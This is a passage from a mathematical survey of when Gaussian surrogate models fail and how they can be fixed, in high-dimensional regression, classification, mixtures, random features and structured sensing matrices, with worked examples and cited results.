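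In simple cases, the directions also do not need to form a convex set. Two projections can each be Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian. For example, let X be standard Gaussian, and let X′ equal X when |X| > 1 and −X otherwise. Then X′ is also standard Gaussian, but X − X′ is zero about a third of the time, so the pair is not jointly Gaussian. If the search set contains only two directions with these projections, the average loss at each direction has the same limit as under the surrogate, and so does the smaller of the two averages. This argument fails with exponentially many candidates, and the proof uses joint Gaussianity.

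### A spiked signal behind a quantised channel

In matrix sensing, the non-Gaussian direction can be the signal S* itself. Nguyen and colleagues test this with a label that is +1 if Tr[ΦS*] plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 exceeds 1.75, −1 if the sum is below −1.75, and 0 otherwise.

They compare two signals with the same energy, Tr[S*²]/d = 1. The bounded signal has eigenvalues +1 and −1 in equal numbers. The spiked signal has one eigenvalue 0.95√d, which carries 0.95² = 90.25% of the energy, and the remaining eigenvalues have equal size and balanced signs. Under the GOE, the projection Tr[ΦS*] is close to a Gaussian with variance 2 for both signals. Under the rank-one design with the spiked signal, it behaves for large d like

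0.95 (g² − 1) + √0.195 ζ,

where g and ζ are independent standard Gaussians. The first term is never below −0.95, so the label −1 almost disappears. Integrating over g and ζ gives the following label frequencies for the spiked signal.

| Label | Rank-one design | GOE |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 9.7% | 11.0% |
| 0 | 88.7% | 78.0% |
| −1 | 1.6% | 11.0% |

A few hundred labels are enough to tell the two designs apart, before any algorithm runs.

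Nguyen and colleagues then run eight iterations of AMP under each design, starting from zero. They take as many measurements as the signal has free entries (500,500 at d = 1,000). The denoiser applies the hyperbolic tangent to the eigenvalues, and the coefficients are fixed in advance and identical for both designs, so adaptive tuning cannot cause a difference. They run ten paired trials at each of d = 400, 800 and 1,000 and compare the squared length of the estimate divided by d.

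For the bounded signal at d = 1,000, the averages under the two designs differ by less than 0.002 at every iteration. For the spiked signal, the difference stays between about −0.14 and −0.15 at all three dimensions and all eight iterations. There were only ten trials per dimension, but the gap is about 70 times larger than for the bounded signal and shows no sign of shrinking.

The first iteration explains most of the gap. The algorithm gives each label a weight g_i, which is 0 for the label 0 and about ±1.2 for ±1, and sums the matrices g_i Φ_i with a common scale factor. The noise variance of this sum is proportional to the average of g_i², and hence to the share of nonzero labels, which is 22% under the GOE but only 11% under the rank-one design. After scaling, the noise variance is about 1.59 for the GOE and 0.81 for the rank-one design. If we ignore the signal's small contribution,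 the eigenvalues follow semicircles with these variances, and their average squared hyperbolic tangent is 0.53 for the GOE and 0.40 for the rank-one design. The rank-one value is lower by about 0.13, slightly less than the gap in the experiment.

With a linear channel, the weights are the labels, and the average squared label is Δ + 2ρ under both designs because it depends only on the projection's variance. This is why the algorithm can miss a spike when the channel is linear. The quantised channel replaces the squared label with the probability that the projection passes a threshold, which depends on the projection's whole distribution.

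Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold 1.75 to make the effect of the skewness visible, and a spike with 90% of the energy is extreme. But the effect also appears without a threshold in the tails. If the channel recorded only the sign of the projection and the signal were a pure spike, the label would be positive 32% of the time under the rank-one design and 50% under the GOE.

### Penalties that discourage concentration

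Restricting the search to a domain of Gaussianity rules out non-Gaussian directions but changes the estimator. Penalties are more common, and their effect depends on how fast they grow. The table compares two unit vectors in dimension p = 10,000, one with all entries equal to ±0.01 and the other equal to e_1.

| Penalty | Evenly spread vector | e_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Σ θ_j² | 1 | 1 |
| Σ \|θ_j\| / √p | 1 | 0.01 |
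| p Σ θ_j⁴ | 1 | 10,000 |

The ridge penalty depends only on the vector's length, not on how that length is spread across coordinates. In the random-sign example it is constant over the search set, so it can't remove e_1 as the minimiser. Among vectors of the same length, the Lasso penalty is smaller for those concentrated on a few coordinates. Similarly, in matrix sensing, the nuclear norm is smaller for matrices concentrated on a few directions. At d = 1,000, the identity matrix has nuclear norm 1,000, while a pure spike with the same Frobenius norm has nuclear norm of about 32.

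A fourth-power penalty prevents concentration. If the penalty is at most C at the minimiser, no coordinate exceeds (C/p)^{1/4}, which is 0.1 for C = 1 and p = 10,000. The matrix version, Tr[S⁴]/d, similarly keeps every eigenvalue below (Cd)^{1/4}, far less than √d. However, Saeed and Montanari's theorem requires a penalty whose slope stays bounded as p grows. The fourth power violates this condition, so universality would need a separate proof.

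### Proving that some minimiser is spread out

Saeed and Montanari give two results that remove the constraint on the size of the coordinates. The result for unpenalised problems with more unknowns than samples requires a minimiser of bounded length. Logistic loss with linearly separable classes, for example, has no minimiser, because scaling up a separating vector always lowers the loss.

This result gives the minimum training loss but does not determine which minimiser an algorithm returns, which can affect the loss on new data. In the random-sign example with p > 2n, e_1 and many evenly spread unit vectors all have zero or nearly zero training loss. On a fresh sample, e_1 still has zero loss, whereas an evenly spread vector has an expected loss of about 0.52.

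The other result covers i.i.d. subgaussian entries, a single parameter vector of length at most D, and a penalty that is a sum over the coordinates. It uses the fact that such a vector has at most m coordinates larger than D/√m in absolute value. For example, with D = 1 and m = 100, at most 100 coordinates exceed 0.1. The large coordinates therefore form a small set, and it is enough to show that this set cannot lower the minimum.

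- The minimum loss in the Gaussian problem converges to a constant.
- Restricting the Gaussian problem to vectors whose largest coordinate tends to zero leaves this constant unchanged.
- Take a hybrid problem in which m columns of the design keep their real distribution and the others are Gaussian, with m growing more slowly than n. No choice of those columns and their coefficients brings the minimum below the constant.

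The first two conditions concern Gaussian data and hold in the random-sign example when the Gaussian minimum converges, because the surrogate's minimiser is evenly spread. The failure appears in the hybrid problem, where one real column with coefficient 1 already gives zero loss. Finding no large coordinates in a fit to Gaussian data is therefore not enough to establish universality.

Saeed and Montanari use Gaussian comparison inequalities to verify all three conditions for a convex loss with a ridge penalty and for a strictly convex loss without one. They expect the argument to extend to some bowl-shaped non-convex losses. The signal must have no large coordinates, so the result doesn't cover θ* = e_1. It also doesn't cover rank-one designs, whose entries are dependent.

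### Checking a fitted estimate

When no theorem applies, one can inspect the estimate. For independent entries, the natural statistic is the largest coordinate of θ̂ divided by its length. Saeed and Montanari compute it at the minimiser in their random features simulation. For neural tangent features, the corresponding statistic is √d times the operator norm of the coefficient matrix, divided by its Frobenius norm. (They print √d in the denominator, but every matrix would pass that test.)

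Such a ratio is hard to interpret at a single size. At p = 200, the largest coordinate of a random unit vector is about 0.2, the same as a coordinate that holds 4% of the squared length at every p. Likewise, at d = 100, the largest eigenvalue of a GOE matrix is about 0.2 times the Frobenius norm, the same as a spike with 4% of the squared norm. As the dimension grows, the ratio falls for a spread-out estimate and stays constant for a concentrated one, so one should repeat the fit at several dimensions with n/p (or n/d²) fixed.

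The largest coordinate is also the wrong statistic to test for some designs. Every candidate in the single-coordinate example passes the test, and for correlated designs one has to examine Σ^{1/2}θ̂ instead of θ̂. For a non-convex loss, the algorithm may also have stopped at a local minimum. If it stops at an evenly spread vector in the random-sign example, the estimate passes the test even though the global minimum is at e_1.

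Checking the estimate also does not test the signal. In the experiment with quantised labels, the denoiser keeps all eigenvalues of the estimate between −1 and 1, so every iterate after the first denoising step passes the eigenvalue test, even when the signal has a spike. The labels are more informative. A symmetric channel applied to a centred Gaussian projection gives +1 and −1 equally often, so frequencies of 9.7% and 1.6% are evidence that the projection is not Gaussian. Equal frequencies would not show that it is Gaussian, because a signal with two opposite spikes of equal size has a symmetric but non-Gaussian projection.

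A more direct test, which requires no theory of the design, is to compute θ̂ᵀx on fresh samples and compare the histogram with a Gaussian. Training samples are unsuitable because their fitted projections are usually non-Gaussian even for Gaussian data. With 10,000 fresh samples, the standard error of the skewness is about 0.024, which is small enough to detect the harmless skewness of 0.09 that the identity matrix produces at d = 1,000 under the rank-one design. So again one should look at how the skewness changes with d.

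Even if the histogram of θ̂ᵀx is Gaussian, θ̂ᵀx and θ*ᵀx may not be jointly Gaussian, and joint Gaussianity may be necessary when the loss involves both. A non-Gaussian histogram does not prove that the surrogate's predictions are wrong. Yaakoubi and colleagues distinguish score universality from performance universality, and least squares with θ* = e_1 and random-sign design entries has performance universality but not score universality.

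## Data that need a different surrogate

In the random-sign example, restricting the search to evenly spread vectors restores universality. Such a restriction does not help when every projection of the data is non-Gaussian, or when the labels depend on a direction that stays non-Gaussian. In these cases, theorists usually keep the non-Gaussian part of the data and replace only the rest.

### Samples with random lengths

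Let x = r g, where g is a standard Gaussian vector in p dimensions and r is an independent random number, with r² equal to 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average of r² is 1, so x has identity covariance and its Gaussian surrogate is g. For any unit vector θ, the projection θᵀx = r θᵀg has variance 1 and fourth moment

3 E[r⁴] = 3 (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 3.75,

compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Spreading θ over many coordinates changes nothing, because r multiplies the whole sum. No direction of fixed length satisfies the one-dimensional CLT condition.

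Squared loss gives no protection here. Take unpenalised least squares with n = 2p and noise variance 1, and let e be the limiting excess test error. For independent entries, every leverage is close to e/(1 + e). Here the quadratic form behind the leverage carries an extra factor r_i², so h_i is close to r_i²e/(1 + r_i²e). The leverages add up to p, so they average 1/2:

½ [0.5e/(1 + 0.5e) + 1.5e/(1 + 1.5e)] = ½.

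The solution is e = 2/√3 ≈ 1.15, whereas the surrogate gives 1. The mean training loss is the same under both designs, 1 − p/n = 1/2.

Elliptical data have the form x = r M u, where r is a random scale, M is a fixed matrix and u is a random vector. Mai and Liao (2025) summarise earlier results on them in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*. El Karoui showed that the limiting spectrum of the sample covariance depends on the law of r but not on the law of u, provided that quadratic forms of u stay close to their averages. He found the same pattern for the error of ridge-penalised regression when M is the identity and u has independent entries. Adomaityte and colleagues found that classification error also depends on the law of a random scale.

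The appropriate surrogate is therefore r times a Gaussian vector, where r keeps its original distribution. With identity covariance, one can estimate that distribution from the data, because ‖x‖²/p equals r² up to a relative error of about √(2/p), or 4.5% at p = 1,000. At that dimension, most samples from a Gaussian design have ‖x‖²/p between 0.91 and 1.09, while the samples in this example cluster around 0.5 and 1.5.

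### When one Gaussian can replace a mixture

The same example is also a mixture of two Gaussian clusters, both centred at the origin, with covariances 0.5 I and 1.5 I. Mixtures are a common model for data that fall into classes. Whether a single Gaussian can replace a mixture depends largely on the labels.

The easiest case is random labels, which are 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of x. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for such labels, training on a Gaussian mixture gives the same limiting training loss as training on a single Gaussian.

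Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, let the labels depend on a projection θ*ᵀx of the mixture. Their formulas come from the replica method, without a formal proof. They find that the positions of the cluster centres don't affect the training or test error under these conditions:

- The vector θ* is asymptotically orthogonal to every centre, and a related condition holds that also involves the covariances.
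- The penalty is a ridge penalty.
- The loss and the label distribution do not change when the label and the projection both change sign.

If the clusters also share one covariance Σ, the errors equal those of a single centred Gaussian with covariance Σ. As the penalty vanishes, the errors stop depending on Σ, provided that the minimiser is unique. Two classes therefore stop being linearly separable at the same ratio n/p for all such mixtures. Without a shared covariance, the equivalence can fail, as it does for the clusters with covariances 0.5 I and 1.5 I, whose test error under least squares differs from the surrogate's.

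Pesce and colleagues also report that universality breaks when θ* correlates with the cluster centres. For ridge regression, whether it breaks depends on which Gaussian you compare with. Take two equally likely clusters centred at μ and −μ, with ‖μ‖ = 1 and identity covariance within each cluster. Let θ* = μ, with no label noise, n = 1.2p and a penalty parameter of 0.7, as in one of their simulations. Their formula gives a test error of 0.281 for this mixture, compared with 0.316 for a standard Gaussian design. But the mixture as a whole has covariance I + μμᵀ, so the right surrogate is a Gaussian with that covariance, which has exactly the same test error as the mixture.

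The two agree by rotational symmetry. The design matrix of the mixture is X = cμᵀ + Z, where c contains the n cluster signs and Z has independent standard Gaussian entries. The surrogate replaces c with a Gaussian vector of nearly the same length. A rotation of the samples turns one vector into the other, up to the small difference in length, without changing the law of Z or the sum of squares that ridge regression minimises. The argument also works with Gaussian label noise.

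The argument fails for logistic regression, where the loss acts on each sample separately. In simulations with p = 500 and binary labels, Pesce and colleagues found that even a small correlation between θ* and μ made the training error deviate from the Gaussian prediction.

### One Gaussian per class

When the labels are the classes themselves, a natural surrogate is a mixture with one Gaussian per class, each with the mean and covariance of that class. Dandi and colleagues (2023), in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, proved that this surrogate gives the same training and test errors under a conditional version of the one-dimensional CLT condition. Within each class C, the projections must satisfy

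sup over θ ∈ D of | E[φ(θᵀx) | class C] − E φ(θᵀg_C) | → 0

for every bounded Lipschitz function φ, where g_C is the Gaussian vector for class C and D is a set that contains the fitted vector. The projections of the whole data set can then be far from Gaussian.

Mai and Liao point out that one cannot verify this condition from the distribution of the data alone, because it refers to where the fitted vector lies. They study a model in which the answer is explicit. Each sample is a sum of p independent factors,

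x = Σ_k (y s_k + e_k) v_k,

where y = ±1 is the class, the v_k are fixed vectors, and the e_k are independent symmetric noise variables with variance 1. A fixed number q of the factors are informative, meaning that s_k > 0, and the vectors v_k of these factors are orthogonal to all the others. If every e_k is Gaussian, the model is a Gaussian mixture.

For a convex, sufficiently smooth loss with a ridge penalty, Mai and Liao proved that the score of a fresh sample behaves like

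y m + Σ_{k≤q} ψ_k e_k + σ ζ,

where ζ is standard Gaussian and the numbers m, ψ_k and σ solve a small system of equations. The uninformative factors contribute only to the Gaussian term, whatever their distribution, because the classifier spreads its weight over many of them. Each informative factor has a weight ψ_k that does not vanish, so its noise keeps its own shape in the score. The error rate therefore matches that of the class-wise Gaussian surrogate if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian, and in general only then.

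The size and even the direction of the discrepancy can depend on the number of samples. Suppose there is one informative factor with s_1 = √2, the v_k are orthonormal, and e_1 is a random sign. With a very strong ridge penalty, the classifier is proportional to Σ y_i x_i, and the score is, up to a scale factor,

√2 y + e_1 + √(p/(2n)) ζ.

Under the Gaussian surrogate, e_1 is a standard Gaussian instead. This gives the following error rates on fresh samples.

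| n/p | Random-sign factor | Gaussian surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8.4% |

With many samples, the score is close to √2 y ± 1, which always has the sign of y, so the error rate tends to zero. Under the surrogate, Gaussian noise reverses the sign in 7.9% of cases. With few samples, the random-sign factor gives a higher error rate than the surrogate because half of the samples have a score close to zero before the classifier's fluctuations are added.

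The loss function also matters. Mai and Liao show that a classifier trained with squared loss has the same limiting law whether the training data are the real data or the Gaussian mixture. In a simulation with p = 200, a random-sign factor and 100 training samples, the scores of the two classifiers on a million fresh samples were indistinguishable. With the squared hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·score)² and 600 training samples, the scores were very different.

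Earlier work showed that squared loss is optimal for high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, but it can't exploit the non-Gaussian shape of an informative factor. In a simulation with 800 samples and two informative factors, logistic loss did no better than optimally tuned squared loss on Gaussian data, but it did better when one informative factor had random-sign noise. A loss chosen by a Gaussian analysis can therefore be the wrong one for the real data.

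For much more general data, the conjectural formula of Yaakoubi and colleagues likewise lets the score be non-Gaussian only through the projection of x on the mean of the fitted vector. They also determine where that mean can point. Suppose x is the sum of a structured part, which lies in a subspace F and carries all the information about the label, and independent Gaussian noise with covariance C. With the ridge penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², the mean of the fitted vector lies in

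(λI + νC)⁻¹F,

for some positive number ν. For two clusters centred at μ and −μ, it is proportional to (λI + νC)⁻¹μ, which differs from the direction of μ unless μ is an eigenvector of C. The noise still has a Gaussian projection on this vector, so any non-Gaussian behaviour of the score comes from the structured part.

Their assumptions exclude the design x = r g. The Poincaré inequality would bound the variance of ‖x‖ by a constant, because moving x by some distance changes its length by at most that distance. But in the example with r² equal to 0.5 or 1.5, the variance of ‖x‖ is about 0.067p, which grows with p.

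### Tests on images

Gaussian formulas sometimes describe experiments on real images accurately, even though pixel values are neither Gaussian nor independent. Pesce and colleagues took images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and greyscale CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals) and passed them through random features σ(Fω), where ω is the image, F is a Gaussian matrix and σ is the error function, tanh or the sign function. They then generated noisy labels from a random vector θ*.

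With vanishing penalties, the training and test errors of ridge and logistic regression followed the formula for a Gaussian design with identity covariance. With larger penalties, predictions from a Gaussian design with the same covariance as the data agreed with ridge regression on CIFAR-10 features and logistic regression on MNIST features.

Pesce and colleagues ran ridge regression with a vanishing penalty and no random features on raw CIFAR-10 images, their wavelet transforms and their orthogonal projections. The training error matched the Gaussian formula in every case, but the test error clearly deviated. The match in training error carries little information, because the average training loss of least squares is the same for any design with linearly independent columns. Pesce and colleagues attribute the deviation in test error to clusters with unequal covariances, but they did not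 test this explanation separately.

These experiments also used favourable labels, because a random θ* is almost uncorrelated with the cluster centres, whereas the actual categories of the images are closely tied to the clusters. In an MNIST classification example, Yaakoubi and colleagues found that the scores in the two classes were visibly non-Gaussian and that predictions based on Gaussian scores did not match the measured performance. Their formula, which keeps the non-Gaussian projection, fitted the histograms.

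The mixture surrogate has some support for images generated by a neural network. Gerace and colleagues cite a result that, for generalised linear classifiers, Gaussian mixtures behave like data from generative adversarial networks, which learn to imitate real pictures.

### Random features with quadratically many samples

Features computed from exactly Gaussian inputs may still need a surrogate with a non-Gaussian part. One example is the random features σ(w_1ᵀx), …, σ(w_pᵀx) of a standard Gaussian input x in d dimensions. When n and p are proportional to d, the nonlinear remainder of each feature acts as independent noise. When n and p are of order d², the quadratic part of the remainder becomes learnable. For the ReLU, this part accounts for 0.0796 of the remainder's variance of 0.0908.

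Let h(u) = (u² − 1)/√2, which has mean 0 and variance 1 under a standard Gaussian u. The quadratic part of feature j is a constant times

h(w_jᵀx) = √(d/2) w_jᵀΦw_j,  where Φ is the rank-one design built from x.

The ordinary Gaussian surrogate amounts to replacing Φ with a GOE matrix. The quadratic part of the score depends on Φ through Tr[ΦB], where B = Σ a_j w_j w_jᵀ and a_j is the fitted coefficient of feature j. The replacement works as long as B has no dominant eigenvalue.

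If the label depends on x only through uᵀx for a unit vector u, fitting the data can create such an eigenvalue along u. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, illustrate this with ridge regression on all quadratic polynomials of x. For the label h(uᵀx), the score behaves like

a h(G) + b ζ,

where G = uᵀx, ζ is an independent standard Gaussian, and a and b are constants. The ordinary surrogate treats the label and the score as jointly Gaussian. It gives the right squared error, which depends only on second moments, but the wrong value for other errors. For example, a predictor that always returns zero has squared error 1 under both descriptions, but its mean absolute error is 0.68 for the real label and 0.80 for a Gaussian one.

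Wen and colleagues propose the conditional Gaussian equivalent as a remedy. It treats the parts of the features separately, in coordinates where u is the first axis.

- Keep x_1 and the entry Φ₁₁ = (x_1² − 1)/√d as they are.
- Replace the other entries of Φ with independent GOE entries.
- Replace the other coordinates of x in the linear part of the features with fresh Gaussians, independent of those in Φ.
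- Replace all parts of degree three and higher with independent Gaussian noise.

Feature j then becomes

μ_0 + μ_1 (w_jᵀu) G + μ_2 (w_jᵀu)² h(G) + Gaussian terms independent of G,

where μ_0, μ_1 and μ_2 are the averages of σ(ζ), ζσ(ζ) and h(ζ)σ(ζ). The entries Φ₁ₖ with k > 1 also contain x_1, but they have little effect. Apart from the spike along u, the matrix B has only small eigenvalues relative to its Frobenius norm, so its first row is short and contributes almost nothing to the score.

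If the label depends on s directions, the surrogate keeps s coordinates of x and s(s+1)/2 entries of Φ. The rest is Gaussian conditional on these, so the usual Gaussian comparison inequalities apply. They reduce the training and test errors to an optimisation over order s² scalars.

The conditional equivalent coincides with the ordinary surrogate when the label depends on x only through a fixed number of asymptotically Gaussian polynomials, each of pure degree two or more in the Hermite expansion. By the fourth moment theorem, a pure-degree polynomial with variance 1 is asymptotically Gaussian exactly when its fourth moment tends to 3. For degree two, this again means that the matrix of the quadratic form has no dominant eigenvalue. If it has one, the corresponding eigenvector is another direction to keep.

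Wen and colleagues proved that the training error under the random features has the same limit as under the conditional equivalent. Their assumptions include a ridge penalty, a convex loss with bounded slope, and a polynomial activation whose linear coefficient μ_1 shrinks like a small negative power of d. They say the proof needs only minor changes to cover squared loss. For the test error, they also require that the loss has some curvature and that a tilted objective converges in the Gaussian problem, which is similar to Saeed and Montanari's condition.

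The proof swaps samples in two rounds, first replacing the parts of degree three and higher and then the quadratic part. It needs the intermediate model because the parts depend on one another and require different restrictions on the fitted coefficients.

In simulations, the correction matters even at moderate sizes. Wen and colleagues used d = 50, ReLU features and n = 0.5d² = 1,250 samples, and compared labels from a cubic polynomial of a single projection uᵀx with labels from a random cubic polynomial of x. The ordinary surrogate predicts the same errors for both. They trained with squared or hinge loss and tested with squared error or misclassification rate. The ordinary surrogate was accurate in all four combinations for the random polynomial, but for the single projection it was accurate only when both the training and the test loss were squared. The conditional equivalent was accurate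 in all four combinations for the single projection. The theorem does not cover these experiments, because the ReLU is not a polynomial and has μ_1 = 1/2.

The two surrogates also give different predictions for how many features a classifier needs to fit its training labels perfectly. With d = 50 and n = 0.45d², Wen and colleagues estimated the probability of a perfect fit from 60 trials at each setting. The conditional equivalent closely predicted the observed transition, while the ordinary surrogate put the boundary in the wrong place.

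When n and p are of order d^k with k > 2, the surrogate would also have to keep higher-degree non-Gaussian terms. Wen and colleagues leave this construction to a companion paper.

### Measurement matrices with dependent rows

The surrogates so far all replace one sample at a time, which requires independent samples. Engineers in signal processing often choose a structured measurement matrix, such as rows of a cosine transform, so individual samples have no distribution for a central limit theorem to apply to. The surrogate must then replace the whole matrix at once, as it does for dependent noise in spiked matrix models.

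Dudeja, Sen and Lu, in *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices*, define classes of matrices that give the same errors. An n×p matrix belongs to the class of a distribution ν on the non-negative numbers if it has the form X = JS, where S is a diagonal matrix of independent random signs and J is a fixed matrix with the following properties:

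- The largest singular value of J stays bounded.
- The eigenvalues of JᵀJ have the limiting distribution ν, in the sense that all their moments converge.
- For every k, the entries of (JᵀJ)^k differ from those of a multiple of the identity by at most about p^{−1/2}.

The last property means that the right singular vectors of J are generic, so no coordinate of the signal is special. The left singular vectors do not matter, because rotating the measurements changes neither the sum of squares nor the distribution of Gaussian noise.

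One example places an identity matrix next to an n×n orthogonal matrix Q whose entries are all of order 1/√n, such as a cosine transform:

J = (1/√2) [I Q],  with p = 2n.

The rows of J are orthonormal, so JᵀJ has n eigenvalues equal to 1 and n equal to 0, and every positive power of JᵀJ equals JᵀJ. Its diagonal entries are 1/2 and its off-diagonal entries are at most of order 1/√n, as the definition requires.

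The matrix J = [I 0] has the same eigenvalues but fails the last property, since half of the diagonal entries of JᵀJ are 1 and half are 0. It measures only half of the coordinates, so it loses about half of the signal however sparse the signal is. By contrast, noiseless ℓ1 recovery from a Gaussian matrix with n = p/2 succeeds when 10% of the coordinates are nonzero, because it then requires only n/p above about 0.33.

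The eigenvalues matter too. Suppose the signal has independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the noise variance is 1, and n = p/2. The smallest possible error per coordinate is the average of 1/(1 + λ) over the eigenvalues λ of XᵀX. This average is 0.75 for the matrix [I Q]/√2 and 0.78 for a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with the same average column length, so the Gaussian matrix is the wrong surrogate. The natural choice is Λ^{1/2}Vᵀ, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues of XᵀX and V is a uniformly random orthogonal matrix. Gerbelot and colleagues had already derived the limiting error of penalised least squares for this rotationally invariant matrix.

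The main theorem of Dudeja, Sen and Lu covers signals with independent coordinates and convex penalties that act on each coordinate separately. After any fixed number of steps, the iterates of proximal gradient descent (a gradient step on the squared error, followed by a step that shrinks each coordinate) have the same limiting behaviour for all matrices in a class. The same is true of the final estimator if the penalty is strongly convex or the eigenvalues of JᵀJ are bounded away from zero. The Lasso with more unknowns than measurements meets neither condition.

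Such matrices contain very little randomness, since the random signs supply only p independent numbers, compared with np in a matrix with independent entries. The signs are unnecessary if the signal's coordinates are symmetrically distributed and the penalty depends only on the coordinates' absolute values. Multiplying the signal by random signs then leaves its law unchanged, so JS and J give the same distribution of errors.

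Dudeja, Sen and Lu tested the result with p = 2²¹ (about two million) unknowns, 10% of them nonzero, and a penalty that combines absolute values and squares. The cosine-based matrix [I Q]S/√2 gave the same errors as a rotationally invariant matrix with the same eigenvalues, over a range of penalties and at each iteration. The histograms of the nonzero estimated coefficients also agreed. They found the same agreement for a matrix made of several Hadamard blocks with randomly scaled rows, which has a different spectrum.
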